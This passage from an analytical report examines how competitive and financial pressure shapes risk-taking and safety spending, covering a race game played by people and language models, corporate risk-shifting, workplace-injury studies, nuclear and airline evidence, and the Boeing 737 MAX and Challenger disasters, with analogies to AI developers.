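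The rules give players who are far behind another reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so someone who is sure to lose can collect the higher payments at no risk. Fear of losing the race would lead to the same choices, so the choices alone don't reveal the motive. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition adds to unsafe behaviour. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident could harm people outside the race.

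### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how the human participants and seven language models, the AI systems that produce text, played this game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but for different reasons. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did.

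The models differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when it led and 50% when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders were ahead because they had already chosen Unsafe more often. GPT-5.4-nano's choices varied little with position, however the prompt described the executive.

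It is also unclear how well such models follow the race. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model has to know who is ahead to respond sensibly to being behind, so the game is a poor way to learn how companies react to competitive pressure. It is more useful for judging what might happen if companies let such models make these decisions, because changing the description of the executive's attitude to risk moved the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

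### Below target and near the end

A company can fall behind its own target as well as a rival. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that companies set targets from their own past results and those of similar companies, and start searching for solutions when they miss them, rather than constantly looking for the best course of action. The search begins near the problem, so an airline whose flights run late will look at its boarding procedure before it considers replacing its fleet. If the easy remedies fail, managers consider options they would previously have thought too risky.

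Edward Bowman's *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management* (1980) found that in most of the industries it studied, companies with lower profits also had more variable ones. Bowman suggested that troubled companies take more risks. The correlation gives this some support, but bad management could also make profits both low and erratic without anybody deciding to gamble.

March and Zur Shapira later added the danger of failure. In their account, a manager who is focused on a target takes larger risks the further she falls short of it, but if she is focused on the company's survival, she takes smaller risks as failure approaches. A restaurant owner whose takings are 5% below plan might try a new menu. With three weeks' cash left, she might serve only the dishes that always sell or, if she is still focused on the plan, spend the last of the money on a celebrity chef.

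Threat rigidity, Staw and colleagues' theory that organisations under threat fall back on practised habits, leads to a different prediction. A small shortfall is hardly a threat, so little should change. An organisation near collapse should do more of whatever it usually does. This can work well if the danger is familiar, but badly if circumstances have changed. An AI developer under threat might complete all its usual tests and still release a dangerous system, if the new system had faults that those tests were not designed to find.

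| Theory | Small shortfall | Near collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below target | Search for changes and accept somewhat more risk | Larger risks, if managers still have the target in mind |
| Attention to survival | Little effect while survival seems safe | Smaller risks |
| Threat rigidity | Little change | Familiar routines, whether cautious or risky |
| Gambling for resurrection | Little effect while owners have much to lose | Larger risks, if owners are in control |

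A study that compares all troubled companies with all healthy ones could therefore find no effect even if two of these theories were right, because companies that gamble would offset those that retrench.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

The theories of targets and threats are about how managers think, whereas gambling for resurrection requires only owners who want more money and have limited liability. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, gives the classic account of the incentive. Economists call the resulting behaviour "risk-shifting" because the owners shift risk onto their lenders.

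Suppose a firm owes 100 and a safe plan would leave it worth 95, so its owners would get nothing. A risky plan has a 20% chance of leaving it worth 150 and an 80% chance of leaving it worth 40, for an average of 62. The owners would keep 50 if the risky plan succeeded, so they can expect 10 on average, while the lenders can expect 52 instead of 95. The owners therefore do better with the risky plan, even though it lowers the firm's expected value by 33.

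Owners may prefer to gamble even when the firm is solvent. If the safe plan left the firm worth 105, the owners would get 5 and would still prefer the gamble. They would choose the safe plan only if it left the firm worth more than 110. Lenders know this, so they charge risky borrowers more and write covenants into their loans. A covenant is a promise by the borrower, such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of profits. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can demand repayment or set new terms.

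The judgment-proof problem, which the cap on losses in the testing rule represents, can arise without debt or hope of a big win. Suppose a firm must pay for any harm it causes, and its activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 to other people. A precaution costing 30 would halve that chance, preventing 50 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. But a firm with only 400 to lose would save itself 5% of 400, or 20, and would skip it. The firm takes the precaution only if it has more than 600 to lose. Even a rich firm under no financial strain can be judgment proof if the possible harm is larger than everything it owns.

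Liability law can reduce the problem that Shavell identified. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken reasonable care pays nothing when an accident happens. The firm with 400 would therefore spend 30 on the precaution to avoid an expected payment of 40 (10% of 400). The threshold above which firms take the precaution falls from 600 to 300. The rule works only if a court can tell what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult for a new technology with no settled testing methods.

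### What troubled firms have done

The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is the best-known case of gambling for resurrection. Savings and loan associations used the public's deposits to make fixed-rate home loans that lasted decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent. Regulators let many of these stay open, and new laws allowed associations to make riskier investments. Depositors had little reason to withdraw their money because the government insured it. Aretz and colleagues cite two 1997 studies by Benjamin Esty as evidence that the associations increased the risk of their assets.

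As the theory requires, neither lenders nor regulators stopped the owners. But the same laws gave healthy associations new ways to take risks, so not every bad investment was a gamble by one close to failure. Insured deposits alone don't explain the gambling, because distressed commercial banks also had them and mostly retrenched in the study of American banks from 1985 to 1994. Many of the savings and loan associations may have gambled because they had less left to protect than those banks did.

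Evidence of gambling outside finance comes from how firms respond to uncertainty. Firms usually invest less when the future is uncertain, because waiting may show whether a new factory is worth building. Owners of firms close to failure have the opposite incentive, because uncertainty raises their possible gains while lenders bear the worst losses. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) found two signs of gambling in 40 years of data: distressed firms invested more when volatility rose, and their investments in uncertain times created less value. According to Aretz and colleagues, a later study traced the extra investment to firms whose distress was not yet obvious, such as those still meeting their loan terms.

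The strongest evidence for retrenchment comes from *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016), which studied 184 oil and gas companies. These companies can drill exploratory wells, 26% of which failed, or development wells in proven fields, 4% of which failed. A company close to failure could plausibly gamble on exploration, because a well takes at most a few months to drill and a big discovery could rescue the company before its money runs out. In 13% of the company-years in the sample, discoveries were worth at least ten times what the company had spent on exploration.

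But companies with more debt explored less. In the most indebted quarter, the share of investment going to high-risk projects was 21.6% below the average of 32%, a difference of about 7 percentage points. This comparison alone would not show that debt caused the caution, because a company planning few risky projects in the next few years might feel safe borrowing more.

Gilje therefore used the collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. Some companies were hit much harder than others with similar starting debts, because they owned a different mix of oil and gas. In Gilje's 2015 draft, the estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the companies hit harder and from 4% to 18% for the comparison group. Relative to that group, the companies hit harder cut the share of risky projects by 75% of the average share. Total investment afterwards was similar in both groups, so the companies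 hit harder hadn't simply stopped drilling.

The reduction was greatest among companies with bank loans, debts due soon and strict covenants. The loan contracts did not forbid exploration, but a company close to breaking a covenant had reason to keep its bank content. Some managers' impatience for revenue, rather than caution, may explain part of the cut, because a well in a proven field is likely to bring in cash sooner than an exploratory one. The same impatience would push an AI developer towards an early release.

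The hurricane study helps to reconcile these results. It found that moderately distressed firms took more risk after a hurricane and highly distressed firms did not. Aretz and colleagues also divided the moderately distressed firms by whether they had broken their covenants. Those that had kept them took more risk after a hurricane, and those that had broken them took less. Lenders' control can therefore explain why firms in similar financial condition behaved differently. The gambles also led to more failures. Among firms hit by a hurricane, the moderately distressed were 6 percentage points more likely to fail over the next ten years than the highly distressed. Among firms that were not hit, they were 10 points less likely to fail.

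Not all studies find this pattern. Aretz and colleagues cite two earlier ones in which risk was lowest at middling levels of distress, the reverse of the result after hurricanes. But those studies inferred each firm's risk from a model of its asset values, which can change for reasons that managers don't control. Finance chiefs surveyed in America and the Netherlands attached little importance to risk-shifting, but executives have a reason not to admit that they would gamble with their lenders' money.

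### Which conditions decide

In this evidence, whether owners in trouble gamble depends most on whether they still control the firm's decisions. They gamble while they are free to choose, which is often before anyone else has noticed the trouble. Aretz and colleagues describe a legal change that supports this. When American managers had to start considering creditors' interests in high-risk situations, distressed firms' returns became less volatile. But healthy firms' returns also became less volatile, so something besides the incentive to gamble may have changed too.

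Expecting to borrow again should also restrain owners. Jensen and Meckling accepted that a reputation for exploiting lenders would make future capital more expensive. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk-Shifting*, a study of firms before and after they issued debt, is consistent with this. Firms' operations became riskier after they borrowed, and the increase was larger for firms that had low credit ratings or issued no further debt. But firms may borrow because they are about to enter a riskier business, so the debt may not have caused the added risk.

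Owners also have more reason to be careful if their firm can expect large profits by staying in business. Economists call the value of these future profits the firm's franchise value. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) used this idea to explain why American banks had become riskier. Limits on competition had once made a banking licence valuable, so banks were careful not to lose it. As competition increased, the licence became worth less. Keeley found that banks with a more valuable franchise held more capital and paid less interest on large deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Causation could partly run the other way, since investors may pay more for a safe bank.

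In Keeley's argument, competitive pressure increases risk by reducing the profits a firm would lose by failing, which gives the firm less reason to avoid failure. This differs from the race models, where rivals increase risk by making speed more valuable.

But a valuable franchise makes owners careful only if the safe plan can save the firm. If it can't, the franchise gives them more reason to gamble. Suppose the owners of the earlier firm, which owes 100, also have a franchise worth 10 that they would lose if the firm failed and cannot borrow against. If the safe plan leaves the firm worth 105, the owners get 15 from it, including the franchise, and expect only 12 from the gamble, so they play safe. Without the franchise, they would have gambled. If the safe plan leaves the firm worth 95, the firm fails and they lose the franchise. Only the gamble could save it, so the gamble is worth 12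 to them, compared with 10 if there were no franchise.

A gamble must also pay off before the money runs out. Gilje argues that research spending is therefore a poor measure of last-minute gambling, since most projects take years. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with a few months' cash has little to gain from starting an ambitious training run and more from releasing a model it has already finished. The quickest way to release it is to shorten the tests.

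Lenders might not prevent an early release. They restrain gambles that threaten repayment, but a release that brings in steady revenue could make repayment more likely, even if it exposes other people to harm that the developer would never have to pay for. A developer that raises money mainly by selling shares may have no lender with a say in the decision.

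## What financial strain does to spending on safety

A firm can become more dangerous without anyone deciding to take more risks. A factory that is short of cash might put off replacing a worn cable, cancel a training day and leave a supervisor's job unfilled. Each of these saves a little money, and usually nothing goes wrong.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) draws on conversations with people who manage safety to explain why it is easy to cut. Much of the cost is time lost while workers attend training or a faulty machine awaits repair. Companies rarely track the total, so outsiders can't see it fall. The benefit is fewer accidents later, but serious accidents are so rare that a manager can hardly show that the spending helped. Interest on a loan, by contrast, is due on a fixed date. Spending on safety can be large. The drilling company Patterson-UTI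 estimated that it spent $150m on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7% of its total income.

Suppose new machine guards cost $100,000 today and would save a firm $130,000 in injury costs over the next few years (the numbers are invented). A firm with enough cash buys them. If a firm is so short of cash that a dollar today is worth $1.50 to it, the guards effectively cost it $150,000, so it doesn't buy them. In the testing rule, a cash shortage like this raises λ.

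Gambling for resurrection is profitable only because lenders or victims bear the losses. In this example, the owners bear the whole $130,000 and still skip the guards, although nobody wants more risk. Lenders tend to stop a troubled firm from gambling, but they may also push it to save on maintenance because they want their money back soon. An oil company could therefore drill fewer exploratory wells while neglecting its existing ones.

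In theory, debt could make a workplace either more dangerous or safer overall. Debt may force managers to run the business with more discipline, which could prevent accidents, and managers who fear bankruptcy may take extra care to avoid a costly accident.

### Debt, cash and injuries

American employers keep logs of injuries that need more than first aid, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects them from a large sample of workplaces each year. Cohn and Wardlaw matched the logs for 2002–2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 companies. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

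Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt was higher by 22 percentage points of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. That difference in debt is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ. Injuries that kept somebody off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher, and total injuries were 7.7% higher in industries with a lot of buildings and equipment. The study compared each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for trends in its industry and state, because comparing companies that have large debts with those that don't would be misleading. Companies with heavy machinery can borrow against it, and the machinery also injures people. Bad managers may also cause both debts and accidents.

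At a company with 1,000 employees, a 5.6% increase means about two more injuries a year. The effect is modest but larger than earlier estimates of how much an inspection that ends in a fine changes injury rates. Injuries rose after debt did, not the other way around, so the cost of accidents probably doesn't explain the connection. Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat this result as strong evidence of causation, because something else at a workplace could have changed along with the company's debt. The results for cash were weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

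Cohn and Wardlaw's better evidence comes from three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a temporary law let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, credit became scarce, and companies with a lot of debt falling due struggled to replace it. Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell sharply. These swings changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their non-oil businesses, and the study looked only at workplaces in those businesses. For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the workplaces of affected companies with similar workplaces at other companies.

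| Event | Estimated change in injuries | Estimate for a change in cash flow of one standard deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | −2.4% | −8.7% | Not statistically significant in one test within industries |
| Credit crisis | +2.8% | +11.9% | The two groups had different trends before the crisis |
| Oil prices | −3.2% for each 2.7-fold rise in the price | −8.4% | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies |

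One standard deviation of cash flow is 14.6% of a company's assets, more than any of the events added or removed. The larger figures therefore rest on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the cash.

Each event alone is weak evidence, but together the three make a reasonable case that a lack of cash leads to injuries. Whether one event affected a company had almost no connection with whether the others did, so a hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern in three separate tests. The effects of the tax holiday and oil prices were also larger at companies with more debt, as one would expect if the cash relieved a shortage.

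Cutting spending on safety doesn't seem to benefit shareholders. When a company's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its market value was 6.1% lower the next year. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate from this that an injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. They warn against relying on the exact figure, and bad management could cause both the injuries and the lower value. But if the estimate is roughly right, companies that cut safety lose more than they save, which is easier to explain by a shortage of cash than by a calculated gamble by the owners.

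*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) compares workplace injuries across American states, which change their corporate tax rates at different times. Firms pay the tax in each state where they do business. In the year after a tax rise, injuries increased by 6% relative to workplaces in states with no change, and by 9.4% relative to workplaces in counties just across the state border. Neighbouring counties share much of their local economy, so a local recession is unlikely to explain the difference. Tax cuts did not produce a similar fall in injuries, which suggests that firms don't automatically restore safety spending when they have more money.

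The size of the effect is puzzling, however. The average tax rise was 0.8 percentage points, so a firm with $10m of taxable profit in the state would pay $80,000 more. The events that Cohn and Wardlaw studied changed companies' cash by far more but changed injuries by less. Either the tax estimate is too high, or managers were protecting their reported profits rather than running out of cash. The second explanation fits the tax study's finding that the effect was larger at firms that barely met analysts' profit forecasts.

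Firms with more debt do not always have worse safety records. Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* examined 5,492 government inspections of 793 American plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable firms had fewer serious safety violations, as expected if cash shortages reduce spending on safety. But among firms with low profits, those with more debt also had fewer violations. This finding depends on the method, since more debt was associated with more violations when the analysis did not account for lasting differences between plants.

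Violations are also an imperfect measure of danger. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a firm can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. Golbe and Filer suggest that lenders can check equipment more easily than other precautions, so a firm with large debts may buy the equipment that inspectors look for and spend less on other precautions.

Studies of customers and other industries mostly agree that financial strain does harm. According to research that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, product recalls become more likely as a manufacturer's debt rises, and Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt have more deaths. Airlines in financial distress mishandle more baggage and arrive late more often.

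### Pressure from lenders and shareholders

Lenders gain power over a company when it breaks a debt covenant. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) uses this to separate lenders' influence from the effects of financial trouble. A company whose net worth is just below its covenant's minimum is in much the same financial condition as one just above it, but only the first has lost some control to its lenders.

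A study of 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017 found that companies had 22% more health and safety violations in the year after a breach, or about seven more for every 100 companies. The increase was 25% among companies within 20% of the limit. The study also reports that penalties rose by 83%, but its regression coefficient would ordinarily imply about 15%, so the number of violations is a better guide.

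These violations, which Chatterjee and colleagues call "accidents", are offences recorded by government inspectors. Inspectors may come because a worker has complained, so layoffs that anger workers could raise the number of violations without making the workplace more dangerous. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the researchers also found more injuries in a separate government survey. The comparison near the limit supports a causal interpretation, provided that companies just above the limit did not get there by adjusting their accounts.

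Lenders can reduce safety without asking for it, by demanding lower costs and leaving the details to managers. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Antonio Falato and Nellie Liang, who found that companies cut about 10% of their jobs in the year after breaching the terms of a loan. The remaining employees may then have more work and less time to do it safely. Lenders' control can therefore make workplaces more dangerous while reducing the lenders' risk from the company's investments.

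Shareholders can have a similar effect even if a company has plenty of cash. Financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's profits, and investors may sell their shares if profits fall slightly short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell by 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent a share. Managers can raise profits enough to meet a forecast by delaying maintenance or making people work faster.

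In a study of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were on average 12% higher at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, reports that one employee in 24 was injured at the first group of companies, compared with one in 27 at the others. Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen or output per worker had risen, the two ways managers could have reached the target.

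This is a correlation, since no outside event determined which companies would narrowly meet their forecasts. But poor performance alone can't explain it, because companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. In a 2005 survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, which Chatterjee and colleagues cite, many managers also said they reduced spending on maintenance and training to meet profit targets.

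Analysts can also make neglect of safety harder to hide. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. A company followed by many analysts could therefore have fewer injuries overall and still cut corners on safety in a quarter when it is about to miss their forecasts.

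Private-equity buyouts of listed companies help to separate the effect of debt from that of stock-market pressure, because they take a company off the stock market and usually leave it with much of the purchase price as debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after buyouts of listed American companies, whereas injuries should have risen if debt were all that mattered. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. Job cuts were concentrated in relatively safe workplaces, so the companies did not simply get rid of their most dangerous jobs.

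Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw's 2018 draft found no such fall in injury rates at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from pressure for short-term results. But funds choose which companies to buy, and may choose those whose management is easiest to improve, so the buyouts are weaker evidence of causation than the cash shocks. They still show that debt can rise without injuries rising. The new owners may also have seen safety as a way to raise the company's value, since companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market.

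### Does the market punish unsafe firms?

Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, found that dangerous firms tended to survive longer than safe ones. If injuries cost a firm more than prevention would, the reverse should be true. The study covered more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and measured safety by compensation claims for disabling injuries, which include any injury that keeps somebody off work for at least three days.

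Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Rosbach's summary for Oregon State University, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*. The advantage was greatest for older and larger organisations. For those with more than 100 employees, it lasted until claims exceeded about $9m a quarter, which almost never happens. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing.

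Pagell and colleagues conclude that the market does not make workplaces safe. If they are right, injuries are largely an externality, and firms neglect safety even when they have plenty of cash.

But the data do not show why organisations with claims lasted longer. A business with plenty of orders is likely to survive, and its staff may also work harder and get hurt more often. A business that lasts longer also has more years for someone to be injured. No outside event changed how safe these workplaces were, so the study can't establish that neglecting safety helped them survive. The study also does not directly contradict Cohn and Wardlaw's finding on market value, since a company can survive for decades while being worth less than it could be.

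### Airlines and nuclear plants

The evidence for this pattern is mixed in industries where an accident can kill hundreds of people. Golbe and Filer review several early studies. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, had more accidents. In 1986, Golbe had found little relationship between airlines' profits and safety, although her earlier study of American railways in the 1960s suggested that those in financial difficulty had worse safety records. Wayne Talley and Philip Bossert found in 1990 that airlines' profits were related to their maintenance spending, but that this spending was not significantly related to accidents.

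Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Georges Dionne and colleagues that also found more accidents at airlines with lower profit margins. The study found some evidence that debt mattered, but only for airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. The owners of those airlines had little left to lose, so either a willingness to take risks or a lack of money for maintenance could explain the result.

The effect of financial strain on safety is hard to detect when accidents are rare. A company with 10,000 employees and an average injury rate has about 413 injuries a year, so a 10% increase would mean 41 more. If an airline has one serious accident every ten years, a 10% increase would mean one more in a century. A study that finds no effect on airline accidents may therefore have missed a real effect.

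The nuclear evidence has the same difficulty. Jonathan Feinstein's 1989 study measured the financial strength of nuclear plants' owners by their bond ratings and found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) studied a more informative event. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. She found that safety improved after the sales, while the reactors produced more electricity.

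In a summary for the LSE (2014), Hausman acknowledges that her estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems in research on emergency shutdowns and found that the sales had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in data from before 2008. The studies are better evidence that safety did not decline than that it improved.

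The sales tested the effect of tying an owner's income to the market. This differs from financial strain, because a new owner can have plenty of cash. Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents. A reactor that shuts down has no electricity to sell, and an owner in a competitive market can't rely on regulated prices to recover its costs.

### What protects safety when money is short

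This difference in who pays helps explain why strain seems to harm warehouse workers more clearly than people near a reactor. A serious nuclear accident can destroy the plant, and the public will hear about it. A warehouse worker's injured back costs the company far less, and few customers will know. Airlines fall in between. A crash is public, but a small airline may have less reputation to lose, which could explain Rose's result. But small airlines also fly different routes and aircraft, so their finances may not be the reason for that result.

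Publicizing safety records more prominently can reduce injuries. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* cites a 2017 study in which Hans Christensen and colleagues examined a rule requiring American mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Injury rates fell significantly, although the records were already public.

Making injuries more expensive for the firm also seems to reduce them. The Pump Handle reports that, among companies that just met profit forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with higher premiums for workers' compensation insurance. Companies with a lot of government business had fewer injuries than others under the same pressure. Governments often restrict bids from firms with poor safety records, so a manager who cuts training to save money may lose a contract.

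Unions weaken the effect of several pressures. Among companies that just met profit forecasts, injury rates were 6.4% lower where unions had a larger presence. Chatterjee and colleagues found no significant increase in violations after a covenant breach in the quarter of companies with the highest union membership. Tax rises led to more injuries mainly in industries where unions had little bargaining power. Unionised industries differ from others in many ways, but there is an obvious way unions could produce this pattern, since they can object to safety cuts that shareholders and lenders would never notice.

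Regulators may have a similar effect. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that a reactor whose operating licence took 10% longer to review later had about 4% fewer reportable safety events. The result holds with many controls, but reactors that faced long reviews may have differed in ways the data do not capture. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, has a stronger design, because chance determined which workplaces the government inspected. It found that inspections reduced injuries without a detectable loss of jobs.

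A firm's interest in avoiding accidents protects other people only partly, because it covers only the firm's own losses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, a critique of American nuclear policy, reports that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, plant owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators that could prevent a meltdown and save the plant. They spent nothing on filters that would reduce the harm to other people once the plant was lost. An AI developer with the same incentives would pay to prevent failures that drive away its customers before it paid to limit harm to anyone else.

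## Accidents and fast projects blamed on or credited to economic pressure

Injury statistics can show that economic pressure raises the average number of accidents, but not what anyone decided or why. Official inquiries reveal more about the decisions, because investigators can read internal emails and question people under oath. Inquiries usually identify the pressure and the decisions it affected, but they rarely establish whether people would have decided differently without it.

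### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control. The most detailed account of the pressure on Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

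The pressure was mainly competitive. In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably a new small plane towards the end of the decade. Then, according to a New York Times report that the committee cites, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. By July 2011 Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. An industry analyst estimated that a new plane would cost about $10bn and new engines for the old one about $3bn.

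Rivalry therefore changed Boeing's choice of plane. But updating an old design isn't necessarily hasty, and the A320neo was an updated design too. A new plane wouldn't necessarily have been safer either. Regulators grounded Boeing's all-new 787 in January 2013 after battery fires, and investigators found flawed safety assumptions and weak oversight in that case too.

Boeing probably did more harm by making it a condition of the update that pilots of the previous 737 could fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m a plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more planes, so the discount would have come to at least $200m, or at least $391m if Southwest used every option.

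This commercial promise became a design objective for the engineers. The MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, and Boeing added MCAS to correct this. According to notes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a computer-based check on airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials agreed without knowing about the change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

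The link between pressure and the technical fault is weaker. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle sensors, which saved no hardware because the plane already carried both. The chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign told investigators that he hadn't known about the reliance on one sensor, or that MCAS could activate repeatedly. He also hadn't known that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, when federal guidance assumes four. He can't have knowingly accepted these dangers to save time. But the aim of avoiding training gave others a reason not to draw attention to MCAS, and Boeing had cut 2,000 working hours from its tests of the plane's electronics to save money.

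Some of the evidence of haste on Boeing's 737 MAX concerns other dangers and does not explain why the plane's MCAS flight-control software relied on a single sensor. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2018 a supervisor warned that pressure in the factory was damaging the quality of the work.

Without the training target, Boeing would have had much less reason to conceal MCAS, and pilots who knew about it might have saved lives. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same plane had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely.

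Boeing was not under financial strain. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1bn on share buybacks, which suggests investor pressure but not a lack of money for tests. By early 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19bn. Counting only that loss and the Southwest discount, simulator training would have been worth paying for if it lowered the probability of such a disaster by about 2 percentage points. Boeing seems to have underestimated the danger. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, so anyone who blames economic pressure also has to explain why the rules did not stop that pressure from causing harm.

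### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold.

NASA had promised Congress and its customers frequent and affordable flights. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how this affected the shuttle programme. Nine missions in 1985 had already strained it, yet NASA scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. In October 1985 NASA cut $83.3m from the $285.3m that managers said they needed for spare parts and other supplies. To get Challenger ready, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles.

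This is strong evidence that NASA was short of money and resources, but the missing parts did not cause the accident. The crowded schedule is more relevant, because NASA held its main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors later found O-ring erosion in that shuttle's boosters, too late for the review. But engineers had already seen similar damage on earlier flights.

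The crucial decision came in a conference call the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. The forecast was about 26°F (−3°C). One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them asked the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". They came back half an hour later and recommended launching.

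The head of engineering later told the Rogers Commission that his team normally had to show that the rocket was ready to fly, but that evening they were trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, but a contractor can tell that its customer is unhappy without political pressure.

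The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the O-ring seals as normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". The seals were not supposed to erode at all, but when one did in 1981, engineers studied the damage, decided that there was enough margin, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the next case look like something they already understood. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The Rogers Commission gave a harsher account, in which managers failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In the months before the accident, a NASA manager waived a formal launch restriction six times in a row.

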